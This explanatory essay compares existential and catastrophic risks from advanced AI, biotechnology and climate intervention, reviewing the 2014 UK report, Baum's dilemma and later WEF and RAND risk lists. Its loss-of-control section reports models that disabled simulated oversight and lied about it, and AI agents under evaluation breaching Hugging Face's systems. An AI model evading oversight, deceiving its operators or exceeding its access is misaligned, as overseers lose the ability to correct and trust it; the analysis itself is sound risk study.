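# How existential risks from advanced AI compare with those of biotechnology and climate intervention

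## The technologies and the terms of the comparison

Risk analysts often list advanced artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and climate intervention together because each promises large benefits but could also cause, or help to cause, a global catastrophe. A 2014 UK report treated them as one group, and later lists have sorted them differently. People who accept the grouping tend to borrow rules for AI from biology, where scientists and governments have argued about dangerous research for fifty years.

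The comparison raises the questions of why analysts group these fields together and whether their risks are alike in how harm begins, how far it could spread and whether anyone could stop it. A good reason to group the fields does not show that their risks are alike. For example, insurers are interested in both earthquakes and plane crashes, but hardly anyone would prepare for them in the same way.

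### The three fields

General-purpose AI is AI designed to do many kinds of task rather than just one. Developers build it by training a neural network, a program of many connected units, on very large amounts of text, images or computer code. Training adjusts the strength of the connections to improve the program's outputs. Developers do not program the resulting skills by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that even developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour or foresee how it will fail. The report is the second in a series that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. It put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

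More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Development is concentrated in private firms, which produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025, and in the United States, which held three quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. AI abilities have grown fast. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. Developers now also sell AI agents, which pursue a task through many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of late 2026, agents often finish software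 work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Biotechnology uses biological processes to make products and services. Risk analysts are most concerned with work on genomes, the full sets of genetic instructions that organisms carry, which researchers can now read, edit and write. Reading the first human genome took an international project thirteen years and nearly three billion dollars, but a laboratory can now read one for a few hundred dollars. Editing tools such as CRISPR cut DNA at a chosen place to change it, and in 2023 regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease. Synthesis machines write DNA from a digital file. AI has begun to help with the writing. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used a model trained on biological data to design a heavily modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. Unlike most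 industrial products, organisms copy themselves, so a small release may grow. Part of the debate concerns organisms that do not yet exist, above all mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life.

Climate intervention, or geoengineering, is the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate. One family of methods removes carbon dioxide from the air, for instance by planting forests, filtering air through machines or spreading crushed rock that binds the gas. The other reflects a little more sunlight back to space without removing carbon dioxide. The best-known proposal of this second kind is stratospheric aerosol injection, which would add reflective particles to the upper atmosphere.

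The risk debate centres on reflecting sunlight because it would be faster and cheaper than removing carbon dioxide, and harder to stop safely. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so carbon removal would have to grow into a huge industry before it changed the global temperature, and other countries would have decades to watch and object. Reflecting sunlight could cool the planet within a year or two, at a price that a single rich state could pay. It would have to continue as long as the excess carbon dioxide stayed in the air. If it stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly, an effect climate scientists call termination shock. If carbon removal stopped, most of its benefit would remain. No state has yet tried aerosol cooling on a scale that would change the climate, so scientists' knowledge of its dangers comes from computer models and volcanic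 eruptions.

### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the field's two main terms differ in severity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm that humanity may survive and recover from.

A disease that killed 99 percent of the world's 8 billion people would leave 80 million alive, slightly fewer than live in Germany today. One that killed 99.99 percent would still leave 800,000. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 3 to 6 percent of humanity. The same share today would be 240 to 480 million deaths, a global catastrophe but far from extinction. Showing that a technology could kill hundreds of millions of people therefore does not show that it could cause human extinction,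 which requires separate evidence of how the harm would also reach the survivors.

The loss of 99 percent of humanity would be an existential catastrophe if the 80 million survivors later died out or could never again build a complex society. If they rebuilt, even over many centuries, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. An existential catastrophe also doesn't require mass death. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, because it would close off nearly every better future.

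Analysts use the term lock-in for a state that is very damaging or impossible to leave. Lock-in comes in degrees, and a permanent dictatorship is the extreme case. A planet that relied on aerosol cooling and could not safely stop would also be locked in, but people might still live well on it for a long time.

### Two senses of dual-use

Writers on all three fields use the term dual-use, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. The older sense distinguishes civilian from military purposes. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Export rules still use this sense. Commercial drones are an example. DJI, the leading manufacturer,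 opposes any weaponisation of its products, but armed forces have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.

The wider sense of dual use contrasts benefit with harm, whether or not the military is involved, and comes mostly from biology. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) takes it from the Fink Report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004. That report concerned research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly divert, or that could threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security. In 2005, for example, scientists reconstructed the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. Their paper gave historical curiosity as a motive, and in a late revision they added that the fundamental purpose was to protect public health. People then argued about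 whether the benefit justified the danger.

The wider sense can be stretched to cover everything. A kitchen knife or a pick-up truck can serve good and bad purposes; Boulanin and colleagues recall that Toyota's trucks became the favourite vehicles of ISIS. Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose also requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. This is a sensible condition because it excludes the knife, but people can still dispute what counts as demonstrable when the harm has never happened.

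The wider sense of "dual-use" came to cover AI in stages. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave both senses of the term and asked which norms from other dual-use fields would apply to AI. In an early demonstration that followed, according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers took software designed to make molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, made it do the reverse. In 2023 a US executive order adopted the term "dual-use foundation models". *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) records that the order meant models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts towards weapons of mass destruction or enabling powerful cyberattacks. The order also included evading human control through deception, which is more a behaviour of the model than a use of it. President Trump revoked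 the order in January 2025, but its terminology remained in use.

Bengio and colleagues use the wider sense in their 2026 edition, defining dual-use science as research and technology that people can use for benefit, as in healthcare or energy, but can also misuse to cause harm, as in developing biological or chemical weapons. AI and biotechnology both fit that definition easily. Climate intervention fits it less well, because most of the feared damage from reflecting sunlight would come from using the technology as intended, or from stopping its use, rather than from hostile misuse.

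### Accident, misuse and loss of control

An accident is harm that nobody intended. It can happen when a technology fails, as when a self-driving car crashes or a pathogen escapes from a laboratory, or when a technology works as designed but still causes damage. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of the internal combustion engine, whose success led to emissions that helped to warm the planet. Aerosol cooling that lowered the global temperature as planned but also shifted rain away from a farming region would be an accident of this second type, and better engineering alone would not prevent it.

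Misuse means that a person or state deliberately uses the technology to cause harm. Boulanin and colleagues define it somewhat differently, as intentional use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. Their definition works when a fraudster uses a company's chatbot, but it is too narrow for other cases. It excludes a state laboratory that breeds a pathogen for war, because the pathogen's creators intended that use.

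The risk of AI misuse depends largely on uplift, the added ability a person gains from an AI system compared with other available help. A chatbot that repeats what any library holds gives little uplift, even if the text looks alarming. Bengio and colleagues found that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI helps substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, though they wanted larger studies to confirm this. They also left open whether AI would mainly help novices or people who already have the expertise, which matters a good deal because there are far more novices.

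Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against their operators' intentions, in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. Boulanin and colleagues treat it as a form of accident, while Bengio and colleagues place it among malfunctions, alongside invented legal citations and faulty code. A good reason to keep it separate is that a capable AI agent might plan a way around containment, whereas an escaped virus may evolve but cannot plan. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it afterwards. The usual remedy for accidents is to find the fault, repair it and start again, which is much harder if the faulty system can conceal the fault or resist the repair.

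Definitions of loss of control also differ in how severe the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues require that the systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and people then halted them. This incident does not meet the stricter definition, and whether it meets the looser one is debatable.

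Both bodies name much the same three conditions for loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that gives the system the opportunity to do so. In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. By September Bengio, who chaired that assessment and co-chairs the UN panel, said that all three conditions had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and experts still disagree widely about the worst case. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

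One event can follow more than one route. A criminal might set an agent to attack a company and then find that it will not stop, turning misuse into loss of control. Other harms follow none of the three routes. Boulanin and colleagues call these structural risks, and their examples include mass unemployment that leads to unrest and a slow decline in human skill as people rely on machines to think for them. Even if each decision to rely on AI is reasonable, society could end up unable to take its decisions back.

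## The 2014 UK report that grouped the three fields

In November 2014 Mark Walport, then Chief Scientific Adviser to the UK government, published an annual report on innovation and risk. He and a colleague wrote the short main volume, and outside experts wrote a longer volume of evidence. In the evidence volume's chapter *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, the Oxford researchers Beckstead and Ord (2014) named engineered pathogens, advanced AI and geoengineering as possible sources of existential risk in the coming decades.

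Wilson (2012), in *Emerging Technologies*, had already grouped the same three fields with nanotechnology and called for a single treaty to cover them all. Beckstead et al. (2014), in *Unprecedented technological risks*, a working paper that accompanied the chapter, added distributed manufacturing, which they feared could spread nuclear weapons, and described the whole group as dual-use.

The chapter did not state UK policy. In his foreword to the evidence volume (Government Office for Science, *Innovation*, 2014), Walport noted that the chapters gave their authors' personal views. In the main volume, also titled *Innovation*, Walport and Craig (2014) called existential risk a "very narrow class of risk". They warned against the "Pandora's box" argument that a new technology may have unforeseen consequences that threaten the human race. People had opened that box, they replied, when they discovered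 fire. They wanted governments to judge particular uses of a technology, so that regulators considering a genetically modified organism, for example, should ask which gene, in which organism and for what purpose. This advice is harder to follow for general-purpose AI, because its developers cannot list all the uses that customers will find.

### The survival record

Beckstead and Ord began with the benefits of technology. Over 150 years, average income in the UK rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80. Those gains already account for the period's industrial accidents and other harms, so technology has been well worth its ordinary risks. But a technology that could end humanity would be an exception, and past gains would not show that it was safe.

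To show that these technologies deserve more attention than asteroids or volcanoes, the report first estimated the risk of human extinction from natural disasters. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If such disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping out humanity in any century, humans would have had a 99.8 percent chance of surviving each century but only a 1.8 percent chance of surviving all 2,000 (0.998^2000). Humanity would have been very lucky to last this long, so the true risk is probably lower.

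They repeated the calculation for *Homo erectus*, an ancestor that lasted about 1.8 million years, or 18,000 centuries, with a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. They gave both chances of survival as below 2 percent, but the figure for *Homo erectus* should be 2.7 percent. A 2 percent chance would require a risk of about 1 in 4,600. The error doesn't change their conclusion. The percentages themselves are easier to misinterpret. The 1.8 percent figure is the chance that humans would have survived if the risk were 1 in 500, not the chance that the risk is 1 in 500.

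Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall later made the argument more exact in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which makes the chance of surviving t years e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so they ruled out higher rates. At 1 in 87,000, it is one in ten, so they called higher rates unlikely. If the count starts at the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the one-in-ten limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

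One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species needed 200,000 years to develop science, its scientists would always look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, even if almost every such species had died out earlier. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used several models to test how much this biases the estimate. The bias is small if a species can develop science early by luck, because in a very dangerous world the few species that succeeded would mostly have short histories. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias less than doubles the limits on risk. The bias becomes severe only if science takes an almost fixed time to develop. They found this implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

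There is much less evidence about technological risks. Beckstead and Ord relied on the example of nuclear weapons, and on President Kennedy's later remark that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". They doubted that humanity could survive 500 or 5,000 centuries of such dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a rough calculation. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, Kennedy's lower figure would imply a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction in 1962 alone, more than four times their highest limit for natural causes. But this calculation depends on an assumed one in a thousand chance and one person's impression of a crisis.

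### What the survival record leaves open

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that humanity's survival record can put an upper bound only on risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Early humans faced volcanoes but not engineered viruses, so their survival is not evidence that engineered viruses are either safe or dangerous. The record shows that natural extinction is unlikely, but it can't be used to estimate the probability of extinction from AI, biotechnology or geoengineering.

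Risk analysts use a formula to estimate the yearly probability of an event that has never happened. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives it as 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without the event. The result is 1 in 600,000 for natural extinction, based on 200,000 years, and 1 in 231 for nuclear weapons, which were 77 years old when Baum wrote. The second figure is some 2,600 times higher only because the record is shorter. The formula gives the same 1 in 231 for the microwave oven, also invented in 1945, and 1 in 12 for anything four years old. People need to know how a new technology could cause a catastrophe before they can say much about its risk.

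Baum also questions the low estimate for natural risks. Modern societies depend on systems that early humans did not have. A solar storm strong enough to disable power grids would have done early humans little harm, but today it could be a disaster. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so 200,000 years of human survival provide little evidence of whether it would withstand such a shock. This objection is stronger for the collapse of civilisation than for extinction. It narrows the gap between natural and technological risk but does not show which is larger.

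The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt instead studied past disasters in his essay *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, or about two per century. All were epidemics, wars or famines. Steinhardt looked for features that new technologies share with these past causes of disaster. He argued that newness alone is a poor reason to expect catastrophe, because people have introduced many technologies and none has directly caused a disaster of that size. To do worldwide harm, something must either start on a global scale or have a way to reach it, such as copying itself or coordinating many actors.

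Engineered pathogens copy themselves, and AI systems can be copied, adapt and work together. Geoengineering, which Steinhardt did not discuss, would start on a global scale. How widely harm could spread is a better reason for grouping the three fields than their newness, though it doesn't show how likely that harm is.

### Why the risks are hard to regulate

Beckstead and Ord gave four reasons why these risks are hard to regulate:

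- The stakes are so large that even a tiny probability can carry an unacceptable expected cost. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations.
- The technologies are likely to be much harder to control than nuclear weapons, because small states or even private groups may eventually be able to cause global harm.
- Development may be unexpectedly fast and catch politicians off guard.
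- Governments cannot learn by trial and error if one error could end humanity.

The reasoning about expected cost could justify precautions against almost anything, since critics can rarely prove that a danger is impossible. Beckstead and Ord therefore limited it to risks that are scientifically plausible enough, but they did not say how plausible a risk must be.

The report's claim about control is most convincing for pathogens, since engineering a virus takes modest knowledge and equipment compared with building a nuclear bomb. It is least convincing for aerosol cooling, which would need years of flights that other states could see. AI is a mixed case because few organisations can afford to develop a leading system, but copying a finished one costs very little.

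Trial and error also works better for some of these technologies than Beckstead and Ord suggested. AI developers have learned from limited failures, such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Those lessons will help with a larger failure only if it resembles the smaller ones, and a more capable system might fail in a new way or conceal the fault.

The report also described four political obstacles. First, protection from extinction is a global public good, so everyone benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the cost to others, and one country that refuses to cooperate may undo the work of the rest. Second, precautions against untried technologies are speculative, so governments will struggle to agree on them. Third, the costs of regulation fall on a few industries and agencies, which notice them, while the benefits are spread thinly and are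 mostly invisible. Fourth, many of the people who would benefit have not been born, so they cannot vote.

These obstacles are real but not unique to the three fields, since efforts to cut carbon emissions face nearly all of them. The obstacles also fit geoengineering less well than AI or biotechnology. Aerosol cooling has no large industry to resist regulation. Because it would be cheap, it also presents almost the opposite problem from a public good that nobody wants to pay for, as one country might act too readily while others objected.

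### Five features the technologies may share

Beckstead and Ord gave pathogens and AI a section each but said little about geoengineering themselves, leaving it to a case study by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered using reflective aerosols and adding iron to the ocean, which might increase the growth of plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. They used geoengineering to illustrate five features of existential risk from technology.

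The report starts with a benefit that comes with a small, hard-to-assess risk of catastrophic side effects. Geoengineering fits this description well, because people would use it to reduce the harm from warming, and it might damage the climate or marine life in unexpected ways. Biotechnology can have dangerous side effects too. In 2001 Australian researchers accidentally made mousepox, a normally mild disease of mice, so deadly that it killed 60 percent of infected animals, including some that were immune to the original virus. But a terrorist group that released an engineered pathogen would intend to cause mass death. AI could cause harm as a side effect or through deliberate misuse, and experts disagree about whether its risk is small.

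Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh also pointed to global reach. A decision to cool the planet affects everyone, so one mistake could harm all of humanity. They thought synthetic biology and AI were also unlikely to stay within one country. This is true of organisms that spread, but most biotechnology has local effects. A gene therapy for sickle-cell disease, for example, changes one patient's cells. Even contagious diseases have a natural limit, since a pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of people to infect. Beckstead and Ord feared that engineering could overcome that limit. AI spreads worldwide mainly because companies sell it and people copy it. A government can block a foreign chatbot at its border more easily than it can block a virus or a change in sunlight, though a system that escaped its operators' control might get around the block.

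Lock-in takes a different form in each field. Aerosol cooling carries the danger of termination shock if it stops. A pathogen that has spread cannot be recalled, but nobody comes to depend on it, and vaccines may eventually eradicate it, as they did smallpox. Societies can come to depend on AI as they depend on electricity, so switching it off would be possible but very disruptive. Loss of control could be worse, because the system might prevent people from switching it off.

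Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that once a technology is available, doing nothing is also a decision with lasting consequences. Walport and Craig made a similar point about all innovation. The argument is a weak reason for grouping these three fields, because it also applies to a new medicine or railway. But it is a useful reminder that refusing geoengineering would mean accepting more warming, and that stopping medical research would lead to more deaths.

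Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that geoengineering differs from other technologies in an important way, because people can feasibly leave it unused. In 2014 they thought this was perhaps the default. Other technologies bring short-term benefits and profits, which give companies strong reasons to develop them whatever the long-term risk, so they thought the task there was to steer development away from catastrophe. A ban on deploying aerosol cooling would take away something nobody relies on yet, whereas a ban on general-purpose AI would take away a product already in everyday use. Biotechnology lies between the two, because governments could forbid a few dangerous kinds of research without giving up most of medicine.

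The last feature they named was that a few people could hold great power. A single nation, or even a wealthy individual, could in principle decide to deploy geoengineering. Beckstead and Ord feared that AI could give one country "a decisive strategic advantage", and that a single undetected terrorist group might one day engineer and release a pathogen. These examples raise two different problems. If very few people hold a great power, they may abuse it, and sharing control may help. But sharing the technology makes things worse when any small group could use it to cause a catastrophe, because there may be thousands of such groups. AI poses both problems, because a few firms build the leading systems but far more people can use or copy them.

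### Baum's choice between using a technology and living without it

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) made a similar grouping by asking when a dangerous technology would be worth the risk. Baum compared stratospheric geoengineering with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is intelligent across a wide range of subjects. In both cases, humanity must decide whether to use a technology that would greatly improve life if it worked but could destroy civilisation if it failed.

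Baum compared the choice to Russian roulette. Most people would refuse to play for a million dollars, but someone poor and seriously ill might accept if the money would buy a cure. The decision therefore depends on how likely the technology is to fail, how bad the failure would be, and what would happen to humanity without the technology.

Baum thought too much was uncertain to give a good answer on geoengineering, but that warming was not yet bad enough to justify the risk. If civilisation could endure ordinary warming but not the sudden warming that would follow if geoengineering stopped, perhaps because of a war or pandemic, Baum thought it might be best not to use it, however painful the warming and however unlikely the stop. This rule could require billions of people to suffer to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, and it makes sense only to someone who gives enormous weight to future generations.

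Some of Baum's AGI examples show why averages may not be enough to decide whether to use the technology. Suppose an AGI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of doubling the population with no loss in quality of life. Using it would not change the expected population. If the chance of doubling were 51 percent, the expected population would be 2 percent higher, but few people would risk everyone's life for that. In another example, the AGI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60 percent chance of dying out from other causes. If a successful AGI removed those dangers, using it would raise the chance of survival from 40 to 50 percent. Baum posed these as questions and did not say how much risk would be acceptable.

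People can therefore reduce the risk from both technologies by making them less tempting. Cutting emissions would weaken the case for geoengineering and reduce the shock if geoengineering stopped. Peace and less poverty would weaken the case for a desperate gamble on AGI. Baum listed fusion power and space colonisation among the new technologies that escape the dilemma because they offer large benefits with little risk of catastrophe.

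Preventing AGI might mean giving up much of modern computing, because AGI would be built on ordinary computers and software that were already important to the economy. Refusing geoengineering would require no such sacrifice. Governments can also put off a decision on geoengineering while they watch temperatures rise, but in 2014 experts disagreed sharply about when AGI would arrive, and some doubted that it ever would.

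Baum's dilemma fits deliberate uses of a technology better than misuse, because nobody needs to weigh the benefits of a terrorist's pathogen. The dilemma also treats humanity as a single actor deciding whether to use the technology. In practice, one state might start cooling the planet, or one company might build an AGI, without asking anyone else. Baum recognised the need for procedures to stop bad gambles, but a company that expects a rival to go ahead has a reason to gamble even if everyone would be safer waiting.

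### What has changed in AI since 2014

Beckstead and Ord wrote that general AI existed "only in very primitive forms", giving the example of a program that learned to play computer games by trial and error from on-screen images. That description is now badly out of date, since AI agents can carry out long software tasks. The warning that progress might surprise politicians has held up much better.

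Beckstead and Ord also reported a survey, begun in 2012, in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Only 29 replied. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070, and an 8 percent chance that the long-term result would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Machines did not reach that standard by 2024, which is consistent with a forecast that gave it only a 10 percent chance. Beckstead and Ord were right to be cautious about the survey, since few people answered and being good at building AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on society.

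In 2009, a panel of about 20 leading researchers, meeting under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had reached a more reassuring view. They doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and treated the worry as coming mainly from the public and science fiction. That description no longer fits, since prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio now take loss of control seriously. It is harder to tell whether the panel was right to doubt the outcome itself, because no large-scale loss of control has happened.

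Some of Baum's assumptions are also dated. Baum wrote that an AGI could run on any sufficiently powerful computer and, unlike a nuclear weapon, would need no exotic materials. The leading systems now depend on huge clusters of specialised chips, which gives governments something to regulate. Baum also expected an AGI to do exactly what its programmers told it to do, so that disaster would come from badly chosen instructions. But today's trained systems sometimes act against clear instructions.

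Baum thought humanity did not yet need to decide whether to launch an AGI. Since then, companies have released a series of general-purpose systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, so there may never be a single launch for humanity to approve or refuse.

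## Three later risk lists that sort the fields differently

The 2014 grouping was based on features such as global reach and lock-in. Three later lists sort AI, biotechnology and climate intervention by other criteria. A European think tank looked for technologies that governments oversee too little. The World Economic Forum asked experts to score a long list of dangers, and the US research organisation RAND started from the disasters that emergency planners might face. These different purposes explain much of the disagreement about where the three fields belong.

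### Five technologies that outpace their regulators

*Five Emerging Technologies to Act On Now* (2024) groups advanced AI, biotechnology and climate intervention with neurotechnology and quantum technology. Graabak, Koomen and Reddel wrote it for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and addressed it to the politicians about to begin a new term in the EU's institutions. Neurotechnology means devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it. Quantum technology uses quantum physics for measurement, communication and computing. The main fear is that a powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that protects banks and most online communication.

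They gave four reasons for treating the five together:

- The technologies are developing fast.
- People can use them in many ways, which makes the effects hard to predict.
- A few actors, often private companies, control them without enough public input, and regulators lack the knowledge and staff to keep up.
- The technologies reinforce one another. AI matters most here, because they expected it to make the other four both more powerful and easier to obtain.

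These reasons fit some of the fields much better than others. Biotechnology has moved fast, and the price of reading a genome has fallen far more steeply than that of solar cells, a famous case of falling costs. Climate intervention has no comparable record. One expert told the think tank that the aircraft and infrastructure for aerosol cooling would take more than ten years to prepare. The case for urgency was that diplomacy may take even longer, since governments negotiated for 30 years before they agreed to move away from fossil fuels. Aerosol cooling also has only one main use, so although its side effects are hard to predict, it doesn't raise the same problem as a product that customers may use in unexpected ways.

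Control by a few private actors describes AI well, but it fits quantum technology less well because governments had invested about $55 billion in it. In biology, Graabak and colleagues worried about wide access to dangerous information, which is nearly the opposite problem. They quoted the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start a pandemic. For aerosol cooling, they feared that a country suffering badly from warming might launch a small, showy deployment on its own, which would probably cool the planet very little but could still provoke a conflict.

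The argument about mutual reinforcement is strongest for AI and biology, because AI could help people without much training design a pathogen. Graabak and colleagues also expected brain devices that run on AI to inherit its biases and security flaws. In their chapter on climate intervention, they describe no way AI would speed it up. AI may well improve climate models, but someone would still have to build and fly the planes to carry it out.

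The list draws attention to weak oversight and to links between fields that separate agencies might miss. It gives little indication of how bad the harms could be, and includes both the sale of headset users' brain data to advertisers and a pandemic that might kill billions. Graabak and colleagues asked the EU for an integrated approach, yet most of their detailed proposals apply to one field at a time, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or setting new encryption standards. They also discussed international limits on the spread of AI, perhaps enforced through access to computing power, in case systems kept growing more capable, as they since have. The proposals that cover all five fields are more general: fund research, educate regulators and review the rules often. The grouping is therefore a better argument for a well-staffed technology office than for a common set of rules.

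### The World Economic Forum's separate entry for AI

The World Economic Forum surveys experts each year about global risks. Its *Global Risks Report 2023* listed 32 risks and put all three fields in a single entry, "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies". The examples given were AI, brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geoengineering, quantum computing and the metaverse. Experts therefore could not score AI, biotechnology and geoengineering separately.

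AI received its own entry a year later. An appendix to the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* records the split, which left quantum technology, biotechnology and geoengineering together under the old heading. The Forum explained some of its other changes that year, such as adding seven risks in response to observed trends and removing failures of governance to focus the list on the risks themselves, but it gave no specific reason for separating AI.

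The release of ChatGPT may explain the new entry. OpenAI released it in November 2022, after the earlier survey closed on 5 October 2022 and before the next opened on 4 September 2023. The new entry's definition also mentions generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

Elsewhere in the 2024 edition, the World Economic Forum made two points that could justify the split, though it did not make them for that purpose. It said that anyone with an internet connection can use advanced AI, whereas geoengineering and quantum computing require far more money and technical skill. It also said that AI could amplify the dangers of other technologies, including synthetic biology. Graabak and colleagues used almost the same point about amplification to keep AI in their group. An analyst who accepts this point can reasonably study AI with the other technologies or list it separately.

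The Forum used more than one arrangement even within that edition. In a companion survey, more than 11,000 business leaders in 113 economies chose the risks they thought most threatened their own countries over the next two years. The survey had separate entries for AI and bioengineering but none for geoengineering. That omission makes some sense, because any large deployment was so unlikely within two years.

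By the time of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the gap between the two technology entries was wide. Respondents ranked AI 30th of 33 risks for severity over the next two years but 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. The remaining frontier technologies rose from last place to 25th.

AI's position had hardly changed since it first appeared as a separate entry, when it rose from 29th to 6th. *Global Risks 2034*, a chapter of the World Economic Forum's 2024 edition, attributed that first rise to the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of AI's risks. The Forum suggested that AI ranked low over two years in 2026 because respondents saw its dangers as distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as war and misinformation. The low rank is a forecast if respondents thought AI was distant, but it partly reflects how the Forum divided its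 list if they counted AI's harms under misinformation, which ranked second over two years.

### What the ranks can and cannot show

Respondents score the likely severity of each risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranks the averages. In the 2024 survey, AI averaged 5.3 for the next ten years. Twenty-seven percent of respondents gave it a 7 for that period, compared with 5 percent for the next two years. Some who chose 7 may have been thinking of extinction and others of mass unemployment, but their answers count the same.

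A different question can produce a very different rank. When the Forum asked respondents to name the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, AI came eighth, with 4 percent of the choices, and fewer than 1 percent chose frontier technologies. AI could come eighth on this question and 30th on the other because a small group of very worried people can raise a risk's rank in a single-choice vote but hardly changes an average.

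The survey also measures perception rather than probability. Its respondents come from the Forum's network, not from a sample of specialists in AI or biosecurity. In the 2024 survey, 48 percent worked in the private sector and 38 percent lived in Europe. The experts surveyed for the 2026 rankings answered in August and September 2025, before the AI incidents of the following summer.

The World Economic Forum also sets its threshold for a global risk far below the existential level. It counts any event that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economic output, population or natural resources, so its list includes inflation and labour shortages. AI's fifth place therefore doesn't mean that experts consider it the fifth most likely cause of human extinction.

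The ranks are especially hard to interpret for biotechnology, because the Forum spreads biological harm over several entries. In the 2024 definitions, "infectious diseases" includes the release of man-made pathogens, and another entry covers accidents and attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear materials. Biotechnology remains under frontier technologies, so an engineered pandemic would fit all three entries.

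In 2026 infectious diseases ranked 27th among risks over the next two years, while respondents under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and hazards tenth over the next ten. Such figures cannot be combined into one rank for biotechnology, so the 25th place for frontier technologies is not evidence that experts fear biotechnology less than AI, and it does not show what they think of geoengineering. The World Economic Forum's 2026 edition has a chapter each on quantum technology and AI, but none on biotechnology or geoengineering.

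### RAND's list of disasters

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. A research centre that RAND runs for the department carried out the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six threats: AI, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes.

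The Act listed "emerging technologies" as one of its threats. Willis and colleagues narrowed this to AI and advances in synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems. They moved synthetic biology into the chapter on pandemics, which left AI as the only emerging technology with its own heading. They stated this choice in a footnote but did not argue for it.

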